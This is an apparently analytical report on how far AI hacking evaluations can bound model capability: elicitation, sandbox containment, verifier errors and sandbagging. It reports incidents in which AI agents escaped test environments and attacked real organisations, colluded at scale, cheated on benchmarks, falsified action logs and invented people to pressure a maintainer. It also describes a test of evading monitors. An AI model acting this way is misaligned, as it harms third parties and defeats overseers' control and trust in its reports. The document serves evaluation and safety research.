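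A curve can also flatten because the test gives the model no way to use the extra tokens. A time limit may end the run first, the scaffold may handle a long history badly, or the rules may allow only one answer. If the bookshop evaluator raises the token budget but still ends each run after forty commands, her curve will level off once runs reach that limit, however capable the model is.

In Naptime's experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to level off at about 35% on the memory-flaw tests with the original style of prompt, even with 20 runs. In the Naptime scaffold, it reached 60% with 20 runs and 68% with 40. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the permitted length of each run, it reached 76% with 20 runs. Some of these gains may come from the accidental shortcut, but it was available under the original prompt too. An estimate of the model's limit based only on the original prompt would have been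 less than half of its later 76% score.

Extra tokens do not always help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, scores barely moved between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. The study attributes even these plateaus to its own set-up, because it used one simple scaffold throughout. That seems logically right, but a curve that stayed flat under several good scaffolds would be decent evidence of a ceiling at those budgets. None of these studies has found such a curve for a leading model on hacking tasks.

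Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to do at least part of this work by increasing the number and length of runs until the score stops rising, and to publish the evidence that it has stopped. Of the seven earlier evaluations they reviewed, five had repeated their runs and two had varied their length. None had repeatedly revised the prompt or the scaffold, or trained the model on its own successes.

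### What is known about the other kinds

Evaluators also have to choose how to divide a given number of tokens between runs. The June study compared one long run with ten shorter ones on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 66% to 72%, but the newer models benefited less, and Opus 4.6 did worse. The comparison didn't include the study's hacking tasks, so the result may not hold for them.

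Early studies show the clearest gains from better scaffolds and tools, and there is some newer evidence too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 Chrome flaws. Apart from Mythos Preview, only one model on the scoreboard gained full code execution, and it did so on two flaws, only with a proprietary scaffold. Two is a small number, but with the standard scaffold the model would have had none.

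Several small improvements can add up. When Turtayev and colleagues removed individual features from their final set-up, which had solved 81 tasks, it solved between two and eight fewer. No single feature came close to accounting for the gap between the final set-up and the basic scaffold. An evaluator who tried one such change and gained three tasks might reasonably but wrongly have concluded that further changes would add little.

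Evaluators often cannot separate the effect of a better scaffold from that of a better model. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the company's hard tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits a combination of changes to the models, their training data and the scaffolds, so the increase does not show how much elicitation contributed.

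Adding one sentence to a prompt can reveal ability that an earlier test missed. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, scored 26% on the buffer-overflow tests after 20 Naptime runs with a prompt that didn't mention that the task involved a vulnerability. Adding a sentence to explain this raised the score to 72%. Wei and colleagues also found that letting the model revise its prompt after a failure worked better than running it again. Neither result shows how much a leading model gains from hints about where a flaw lies.

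Most public evidence on further training comes from small models. Wei and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it improved on tasks outside the training set. Twice as much training made its attempts more alike, which lowered its chance of success over many tries. So a method that works can look useless if the evaluator applies too much of it. Attackers can train a model this way only if they have its weights or its developer sells this kind of training as a service.

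Human help is the hardest kind of elicitation to judge. Neither RAND's trial with human participants nor the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues measured what an expert adds to a model. Irregular points to a real hacking campaign, GTG-1002, in which skilled operators used a model for much of the technical work but chose the targets and checked the results themselves. The model reported some vulnerabilities that did not exist, so the operators' checks presumably made it more useful than it would have been alone, but there was no comparison group to measure the difference.

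### What this means for the Firefox test

Anthropic varied the hints and starting points in its first Firefox test, but it didn't report comparing token budgets or scaffolds, training the model further or using expert help. Ben Asher and colleagues give only a combined total of two successes, so readers can't tell whether some hints worked better than others.

Opus 4.6 may well have been capable of more. It was one of the ten models whose capture-the-flag scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, and with ten times the token budget it got more than 50% further through The Last Ones, a simulated company network. But breaking into a network and writing a browser exploit are different skills. A model can use extra tokens to explore a network one machine at a time and still lack an idea it needs for the exploit.

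Other tests suggest that the weakness was real. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.6 never gained full code execution, even in a variant that encouraged models to continue when they stopped early. Cheng and colleagues also describe ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 past flaws. With optional protections switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases (1.7%). Both tests used different targets and scaffolds from the Firefox test, and scores were still very low. But they also limited each attempt, to 300 turns on ExploitBench and two hours on ExploitGym.

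It is also unclear whether the Firefox runs were short. They cost Anthropic roughly $11 each, about as much as AISI paid per run on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. This is only weak evidence, because prices differ between models and many of AISI's runs will have ended well before the limit. Still, the similar cost makes it risky to assume that Anthropic gave the model too few tokens.

The size of any gap is therefore unknown, and we can't estimate it from other tests. A 59% gain from better elicitation, the largest in AISI's study of the ranges, would have raised Opus 4.6's success rate from just under 0.6% to 0.9%. A twentyfold gain, like GPT-4 Turbo's on buffer overflows, would have raised it to 11%. An evaluator would treat those two rates very differently, and Anthropic's published results are compatible with either.

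## Whether the test environment contains the model

All the scores discussed so far assume that the model worked only on the target the evaluator gave it, with only the help she provided. The sandbox is meant to ensure this. Its main purpose is safety, but it also keeps published answers and other models' work away from the model being tested.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real people or organisations during hacking tests. OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated test environment. In Anthropic's tests, an internet connection was open by mistake. AISI's evaluators had given the models internet access on purpose, so no barrier failed.

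### OpenAI: models that defeated the isolation

In July, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 past flaws. It meant each agent (a model working with tools over many steps) to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found flaws in the set-up that the company did not know about, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

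The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack grew out of efforts to learn how the benchmark was scored. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw involved did not allow an attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

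Agents first reached the internet in May, during training, and one OpenAI team noticed, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what had happened. They closed the routes they knew about, which is a weak defence when the system under test is good at finding new ones, and let testing resume. Agents were online again by 8 July, but the investigation that uncovered the rest began only after a security alert on 19 July.

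### Anthropic: a connection left open

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three happened in capture-the-flag tasks from its partner Irregular. The models' prompts described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

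In four of the six runs, the model attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It collected login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. When Anthropic published its findings, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

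Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) raised the count from three to four in September, adding a January incident that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The first review had missed a whole set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than the first review, but a count of known leaks is still a minimum.

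In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular. Again, the environment was wrongly connected to the internet, and the fictional target's name matched a real one.

### AISI: internet access by design

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of an old and a new cyber range, in which seven models made 122 runs. AISI let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped the runs within about an hour. They later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

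In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert humans.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. However, the agents could still reach systems outside AISI.

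Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. None of the 44 runs by the other five models went out of bounds. These shares are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, and several of the actions belonged to one continuous effort. But faulty prompts do not fully explain the behavior, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

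### What a leak does to a score

Most obviously, a model can get answers from outside the test environment. An agent that finds a published solution to the bookshop task will submit "heron-4417" without having found the missing check, and the task verifier will record a success. OpenAI's agents looked for this kind of outside help. One broke into an application where someone was running a related benchmark to look for a solution that an earlier run might have left there, but it found nothing useful.

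A leak can also lower a score. In the four Anthropic runs that hit the same company, the model first had trouble reaching its simulated target. Its actions against the real company then used up part of the run without adding to its score. In a more extreme case, OpenAI's agents broke into two companies' systems, which shows far more ability than most benchmark tasks require, and OpenAI says they did it "for no improvement on evaluation score". The scores therefore left out the strongest evidence of what the models could do.

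The number of break-ins is a poor measure of how many scores are wrong. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which is far too few to shift an average. That count would leave out a run in which the model read a walkthrough on a public website. Reading it would have harmed nobody but would still have spoiled the run's result.

Evaluators normally reset the virtual machine between runs so that each one starts from the same position, but this does not remove what a model has left on the public internet. At AISI, one agent posted an offer of collaboration, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run that broke the rules, the model used a login credential that another developer's model had left in public, according to OpenAI. When a model uses what earlier models left behind,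 its result depends partly on which models ran before it, and comparing it with them is no longer fair.

During the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Evaluators keep such data private so that models can't learn the answers in training. If a copy ends up in a training set, it could inflate scores long after the public copy is removed.

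Information can leak even when the model stays inside the sandbox. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Agents that pool their work

The agents in the OpenAI incident worked together, which is probably the most important part of the incident for measurement. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work and shared what they found. OpenAI says this took their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone", and METR also concluded that they reached milestones no single agent could have reached.

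A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a one in ten chance of making each of them. An agent working alone needs all three, so it succeeds 0.1% of the time. For 100 agents, the chance that the attack succeeds depends on whether they can share:

working separately: 1 − (1 − 0.1³)^100 ≈ 10%

sharing discoveries: (1 − 0.9^100)³ ≈ 99.99%

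An evaluator who kept the agents apart would measure a success rate of about 0.1%, which would be accurate for one agent but badly misleading about a group. If the agents secretly shared what they found, and each had time to use it, nearly all 100 runs would pass. The evaluator would then mistakenly conclude that a single agent succeeds close to 100% of the time.

Real agents are less efficient than this. OpenAI's agents sometimes got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. Neither OpenAI nor METR quantifies how much the sharing helped, so nobody can say how far a single-agent test understates what a group can do. But an attacker would not have to wait for agents to find one another by accident, because OpenAI already trains and sells systems in which agents communicate while working on the same task.

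Sharing also undermines the statistics, because the formula for a string of failures applies only to independent runs. In the OpenAI incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to gather information for the others, so a run could fail because the agent chose to help. Sharing makes the token budget harder to interpret too, because an agent that builds on the work of a hundred others may itself use only a small part of the tokens behind its success.

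An evaluator who wants a ceiling therefore needs one kind of test with agents that really are separate and another with agents that are allowed to cooperate. Letting agents cooperate is a form of elicitation, like using a better scaffold or a larger budget, and it raises the same question of how much is enough, in this case how many agents.

### Realism against containment

Cutting off the internet would prevent many of these problems but also weaken the test. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so a model without internet access may fail for lack of a common tool that a criminal could quickly get. AISI allowed internet access for this reason and says the practice was common. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

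As a compromise, evaluators can stock the sandbox with tools in advance, though they then have to guess which ones the model will need. They can also leave one narrow opening for approved software, but when OpenAI did this, the isolation failed at that opening. A third option is to simulate the outside world. AISI used simulations, which put no real project at risk, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

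The more realistic a simulated range is, the harder it is for a model to notice that it has left the range. Anthropic points out that ranges often contain realistic details, so a realistic appearance is not clear evidence that a target is real. Its models had also been told, wrongly, that they were offline. They responded differently as evidence mounted that they were not in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was not. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. Anthropic thinks this may reflect progress but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

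Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy. Anthropic believes that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI's experience makes this less convincing. Its prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI, though it did not set rules for using the internet. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November, warns evaluators against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting what agents are permitted to do, giving them credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. These measures would provide some protection even if a model ignored its instructions.

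### Pauses and repairs

Several organisations halted or paused some of their testing within about ten days. OpenAI began shutting down its ExploitGym runs on 19 July. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and Irregular paused the evaluations in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet. AISI stopped its range tests on 28 July and then suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months.

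The most dangerous kind of test was on hold at AISI in August, when OpenAI warned about Astra, a model that needed such testing. A leaky sandbox can spoil one result, but a pause leaves a developer with no result, so it must either wait or decide with less evidence.

AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it first completed three changes, with support from the NCSC:

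- It tightened the controls on internet access. Evaluators now have to justify access for each test, where previously it was the default in cyber ranges.
- It introduced monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the agreed scope. In July, only general security monitoring had caught the problem, three days after the first unsanctioned actions.
- It reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It had promised to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

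The last of these should also improve the measurements, because failing an impossible task is no evidence about a model's limits. Impossible tasks also seem to have led agents to go out of bounds at both OpenAI and AISI.

OpenAI has rebuilt its research environments so that one compromised component should not be enough to give a model internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers' environments more rigorously.

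### What the public safeguards would have done

Both developers say these incidents do not reflect the products they sell. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that its models were intentionally run without cyber safeguards in both the Irregular and the AISI tests. In its July account, the company said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in the Irregular incidents, but it gave no test results to support this.

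After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer over a set of the agents' actions and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. The monitors OpenAI had in late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied the incident by then, so these monitors may do less well against something new.

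Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. Seven might have been too few to carry out the attack, or one might have been enough.

These replies offer reasonable reassurance about ordinary customers. They help an evaluator less, because the instructions and software that made OpenAI's models behave better might also lower their scores.

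Monitoring, by contrast, need not change what the model attempts. An evaluator can let a model attack the bookshop without any refusals or filters, and have a second system watch for attacks on shops that aren't hers. If the monitor steps in, she loses only that run. In July, OpenAI already had monitors of this kind on much of its training and internal coding work, but was not running them on the evaluations in which the agents broke out.

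## What a verifier's pass or fail records

The task verifier can record the wrong result even when a model stays inside the test sandbox and works alone. The result is a false pass if the model met the check without the ability the evaluator wanted to measure, and a false fail if the model had the ability but failed because the task was broken or impossible, or the check was too narrow.

In the bookshop task, the model would get a false pass if the evaluator had accidentally left the flag in a file on the model's own machine. It would get a false fail if it broke in, found the right order and submitted "Heron 4417" to a verifier that accepts only "heron-4417". In other cases, whether the result is correct depends on what the evaluator wants to test. If the model guesses the administrator's password and reads the flag without noticing the missing check, the pass is correct for a test of whether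 it can break into the shop, but false for a test of whether it can exploit the missing check.

### How the errors distort a ceiling

False passes inflate a score. If a model stays below a threshold in spite of them, its true score is lower still, so the ceiling holds. They do more harm to claims about a floor. False fails are the bigger danger for a ceiling, because they make a model look safer than it is. The measured score mixes the two errors:

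score = *a*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *a*)*α*

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model has the ability, *β* is the share of those runs that the verifier fails, and *α* is the share of the other runs that it passes. If *a* is 20%, *β* is 30% and *α* is 5%, the score is 14% + 4% = 18%. This is close to the true 20%, even though more than a fifth of the passes are false and the verifier failed almost a third of the runs in which the model had the ability.

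A verifier that misses successes also raises the upper limit on the success rate after a string of failures. If it recognises only a share *s* of successes, *n* straight failures put the success rate below about 3/(*ns*), not 3/*n*. After 300 failures, the limit is 1% with a perfect verifier and 2% with one that misses half of the successes. Impossible tasks raise the limit too. If 100 of the 300 runs were at tasks nobody could solve, the limit for the remaining tasks is 1.5% with a perfect verifier.

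When real successes are rare, even a low rate of false passes can outnumber them. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, at least 4.8% of runs passed because the model crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw. On Cybench, at least 0.3% passed because the model found an answer online. At the CVE-Bench rate, a campaign of 350 runs would produce about 17 false passes, compared with the two real exploits in Anthropic's first Firefox test.

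### Two checks in ExploitGym

ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, is open to both errors. Its 898 flaws come from real software (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026): 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an attack that runs code with unauthorized privileges, which gives the model access to a flag.

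To pass the public version, the model must submit the flag, and an AI judge must then conclude from the record of the run that the model used the flaw it was given.

| Model | Flags captured | Flags captured through the given flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |

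In most cases the judge rejected, the model had come across a more useful flaw close to the given one. Less often, it had decided the given flaw was useless and looked for others. Wang and colleagues regard these cases as an important sign of ability, but they count them as failures so that they can compare models on the same flaws.

When a test is used to set a ceiling on hacking ability, many of the fails given for capturing the flag through a different flaw are false fails, since an attacker can use any flaw that works. Opus 4.6 exploited the given flaw in only 1.7% of tasks but captured the flag in 4.0%. The higher figure is safer to use, although it may include some attacks that the model memorized from public sources.

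OpenAI's internal version did not make the second check, according to METR. That is defensible for a company that wants to know how dangerous a model is, but a flag alone does not show whether the model attacked through another flaw or cheated. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group whose chief scientist joined the investigation, report that the agents found a general way to cheat within hours and then spent days trying to satisfy a stricter scorer than the one OpenAI was using. The public version has the opposite problem, because it records both attacks through another flaw and cheating as failures. An evaluator could avoid both problems by recording the three outcomes separately.

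The AI judge also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 58 flag-capturing runs by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one built on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Both of the Opus judge's errors were false passes among 28 runs that had used some other flaw. For most models, Wang and colleagues used both judges and sent disagreements to a person. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview they used only the Opus judge, so Opus 4.6 graded its own runs and the less accurate judge graded the top-scoring model. If the judge made errors at the same rate on Mythos Preview, about five of that model's 157 successes would be false. That would hardly change the result, though 28 runs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

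### Why an ExploitGym run can fail

Some of the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved may still be possible. METR notes that even the benchmark's designers can find it hard to tell whether a flaw allows an attack. Wang and colleagues reported in May that all the models together had solved 239 tasks. By August, OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 700 at least once. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the 239 solutions all used the given flaw and OpenAI's version did not check for that, but many of the 659 tasks left unsolved in May turned out to be possible.

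*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports the benchmark creators' estimate that 60–70% of the tasks can be solved with the usual protections switched off. That would leave between 269 and 359 impossible tasks, but OpenAI's models failed only 198. If the estimate is right and applies to OpenAI's set-up, the models passed at least 71 tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way. They may have used other flaws or cheated, and a verifier that checks only the flag would accept either.

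Impossible tasks also lower the published scores. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks but 25–29% of the solvable ones. If a developer set a threshold at 20% of the whole benchmark, the model would fall below it, even though it solved well over 20% of the tasks that could measure its ability.

A larger token budget may not help an evaluator if the task is impossible. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the collective cheating effort as their tasks got harder and as they spent more tokens on reasoning. Trying harder to elicit a model's abilities can therefore produce more false passes as well as more real ones.

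AISI's faulty prompts led some agents to treat their range as having no legitimate solution when it had one, so a failure in one of those runs is poor evidence that the model lacked the skill.

Other failures come from the model's choices. Even with the safety filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw impossible to exploit. The verifier gives a zero whether that judgment was right or wrong. Stopping early probably helps explain why Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6.

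Time limits can also cause false fails. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, limit turns instead, arguing that a limit in hours penalises models whose provider is slow. They cite an eightfold difference between models in the number of turns taken on ExploitGym. Their objection is reasonable, but most of that difference seems to come from Opus 4.7 giving up after an average of 14 minutes. Calls per minute varied by a factor of only about 2.6.

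### Stricter verifiers

An evaluator can reduce false passes by making the verifier stricter, as Anthropic did when Claude kept finding tricks in the Firefox test. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes two such fixes, both of which lowered agents' success rates.

Designers can close only the loopholes they have thought of. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, expect more capable agents to keep finding new ones. A stricter check can also reject good work. The paper cites CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of published research. The benchmark accepted too narrow a range of answers and so underestimated Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of software tasks, caused a 16% underestimate for Sonnet 4.5. Neither benchmark tests hacking, but errors of that size would matter for a model just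 below a cyber threshold.

Lee and Brumley also reject AI judges, because the verdict can depend on which model is the judge. ExploitBench, their set of 41 Chrome flaws, uses ordinary programs for every check. The grader tests whether a model has triggered a flaw by running its submission on both the flawed and repaired versions of the software and checking for a difference. Tests of more advanced abilities use a new random challenge each time, so a memorised or guessed answer will fail.

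These checks are more consistent than a judge's opinion, but they measure less. A random challenge can show that a model has gained control over the program's memory, but not which flaw gave it that control. ExploitGym needs a judge because it also has to determine which flaw the model used.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did during a run, can expose errors that the verifier missed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports, though its reviewers could have overlooked some cheating.

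Reviewers have good reason to look for cheating. AISI tested five models for it on capture-the-flag tasks, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so a reviewer who searches only for confessions will miss cases.

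The record may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined from the OpenAI incident. The cases it saw were small and easy to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

Spot checks are also poor at ruling out rare faults, for the same reason that a short string of failures is weak evidence about a rare success. If a reviewer who catches a share *s* of all faults finds none in *n* transcripts, the true fault rate is probably below 3/(*ns*). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives sample sizes that fit this formula. Ruling out a fault rate of 5% takes about 75 transcripts if a person catches 80% of faults, or 120 if an AI scanner catches half. Ruling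 out a rate of 0.3%, the minimum that CAISI found on Cybench, would take the same person about 1,250.

When a model rarely succeeds, checking for false passes is easy. Anthropic had only two successes to examine after about 350 Firefox runs. Any false fails would be among the other 348 or so, which are the runs that matter for a ceiling. Reading failed runs can uncover such errors. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists refusals and faulty tools among the problems that reviewers found. Mohl and colleagues describe an AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts that found a model refusing about 30% of its tasks. The model refused through the submission tool, so an automatic score would have counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

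AI scanners can read far more than people can, but their accuracy varies. Mohl and colleagues compared scanners with human graders on several benchmarks. Broken tools are a common cause of false fails. A scanner built on GPT-5.4 found 74% of the broken-tool problems that people confirmed, and one built on Sonnet 4.6 found 17%. For leaked answers, the figures were 70% and 42%.

The scanners flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking test, as a possible case of leaked answers, probably because a hacker is supposed to look for hidden information. In one run, Opus 4.6 passed using a secret key that it had apparently memorized in training. Neither the scanners nor the human grader could determine whether that was cheating or a fair use of public knowledge. The scanners cannot detect a scoring fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, and Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that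 the human graders may also have missed problems.

### Checking that a task can be solved

The surest way to show that a task is possible is to solve it. An evaluator can keep a reference solution, in this case a working exploit, and run it before each test to confirm that the target and verifier still work. ExploitGym lacks reference solutions for many of its tasks because exploits are so hard to write. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because a solution that doesn't exist can't appear in a model's training data. Without reference solutions, however, they accept more false fails in return for fewer false passes.

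A reference solution would not have caught AISI's faulty prompts. AISI says its new checks also cover whether tasks are correctly specified. Checking every task this way is difficult at a large scale. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks in its training runs, but says unstable infrastructure and subtle errors make it hard to ensure that each task has an intended solution.

A stronger model can show that the tasks a weaker model failed were solvable. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 15 successes within 30 minutes and made almost no further progress. Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark, so the benchmark still contained many solvable tasks when Opus 4.6 levelled off. This is some of the best evidence that Opus 4.6 had reached the limit of its ability to write exploits, at least with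 that scaffold and those instructions.

Realistic tests are the hardest to check in this way. AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there was difficult to interpret until GPT-6 Astra succeeded. Standard protections add to the uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the 157 tasks that Mythos Preview had solved, it solved only 45. Nobody knows how many of the other 112 a better attacker could still solve.

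### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail verifier gives the same zero to a model that never found the flawed code and a model that was one step from taking over the program. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 achievements, which they call flags, although the model doesn't have to retrieve any hidden text. The flags fall into five tiers, with tier 1 the highest.

| Tier | Flags | What the model has achieved |
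|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Reached the flawed code |
| 4 | 3 | Triggered the flaw, for example by causing a crash |
| 3 | 4 | Gained control over memory inside the engine's protected area |
| 2 | 5 | Learned where other memory is, or read or changed it |
| 1 | 2 | Redirected the program, or made it run the attacker's code |

The eight public models usually reached the flawed code and often caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the engine's protected area, and only on one flaw. It redirected the program with the standard scaffold, but needed OpenAI's own scaffold to run code. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test (Anthropic reports 21). A pass-or-fail test with the standard scaffold would have given all eight public models zero, and would not have shown that GPT-5.5 was one step from the top of the ladder on one flaw.

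This helps set a ceiling because it gives the evaluator some idea of how far below the threshold a model is. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which uses the same ladder, separately reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or higher, because several public models had reached tier 3 and then struggled to advance.

The tiers are not evenly spaced. Moving from tier 5 to tier 4 may take a few more attempts, while moving from tier 3 to tier 2 means defeating a protection that Google built to stop attackers at that point. The grader also adds up achievements from separate submissions, so a model can collect several flags without combining them into one attack. A model might stop at a low tier because of a poor scaffold or a small budget. All 41 flaws are in one piece of software, so a model that stops at tier 3 there might get further against a program with weaker protections.

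## Whether models behave differently when tested

A failed run is evidence about a model's ability only if the model tried to succeed. In the bookshop task, a model that could find the missing check might refuse to attack the shop because of its safety training. It might find the flag and deliberately submit a wrong one, which is called sandbagging. Or it might suspect that the evaluator is checking whether it respects limits, and avoid an attack that would have worked. Each of these would lower its score, but the model could also score higher if it attacks more freely because it thinks the shop is simulated.

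### Refusals left over from safety training

Switching off a model's filters does not undo its safety training, so some of its recorded failures may still be refusals. An evaluator can limit this error by counting every refusal as a success, as OpenAI did with Astra's biology test. If a model passes a share *s* of its runs and refuses a share *r*, it would score between *s* and *s* + *r* if it never refused. Leaving out the refused runs gives an estimate of *s*/(1 − *r*), which assumes that the refused tasks were no harder than the rest. Reflection AI did this for Beam on a biology test. Beam scored 37.9% and refused 4.9% of the questions, so its score was 39.8% without those questions and would have been at most 42.8% if it had answered them. The same method works for hacking tests. GPT-5.4 exploited the given flaw in 54 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (6.0%) and refused 36. If it had solved all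 36, it would have scored 10.0%.

Sandboxed tests can't set a useful ceiling when models refuse often, because the score depends too heavily on how refusals are counted. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes an AISI test in which models tried to get out of simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, even with safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded unnoticed. If it refused at the same rate there, its score would be about 16% with refusals counted as failures and about 80% with refusals counted as successes.

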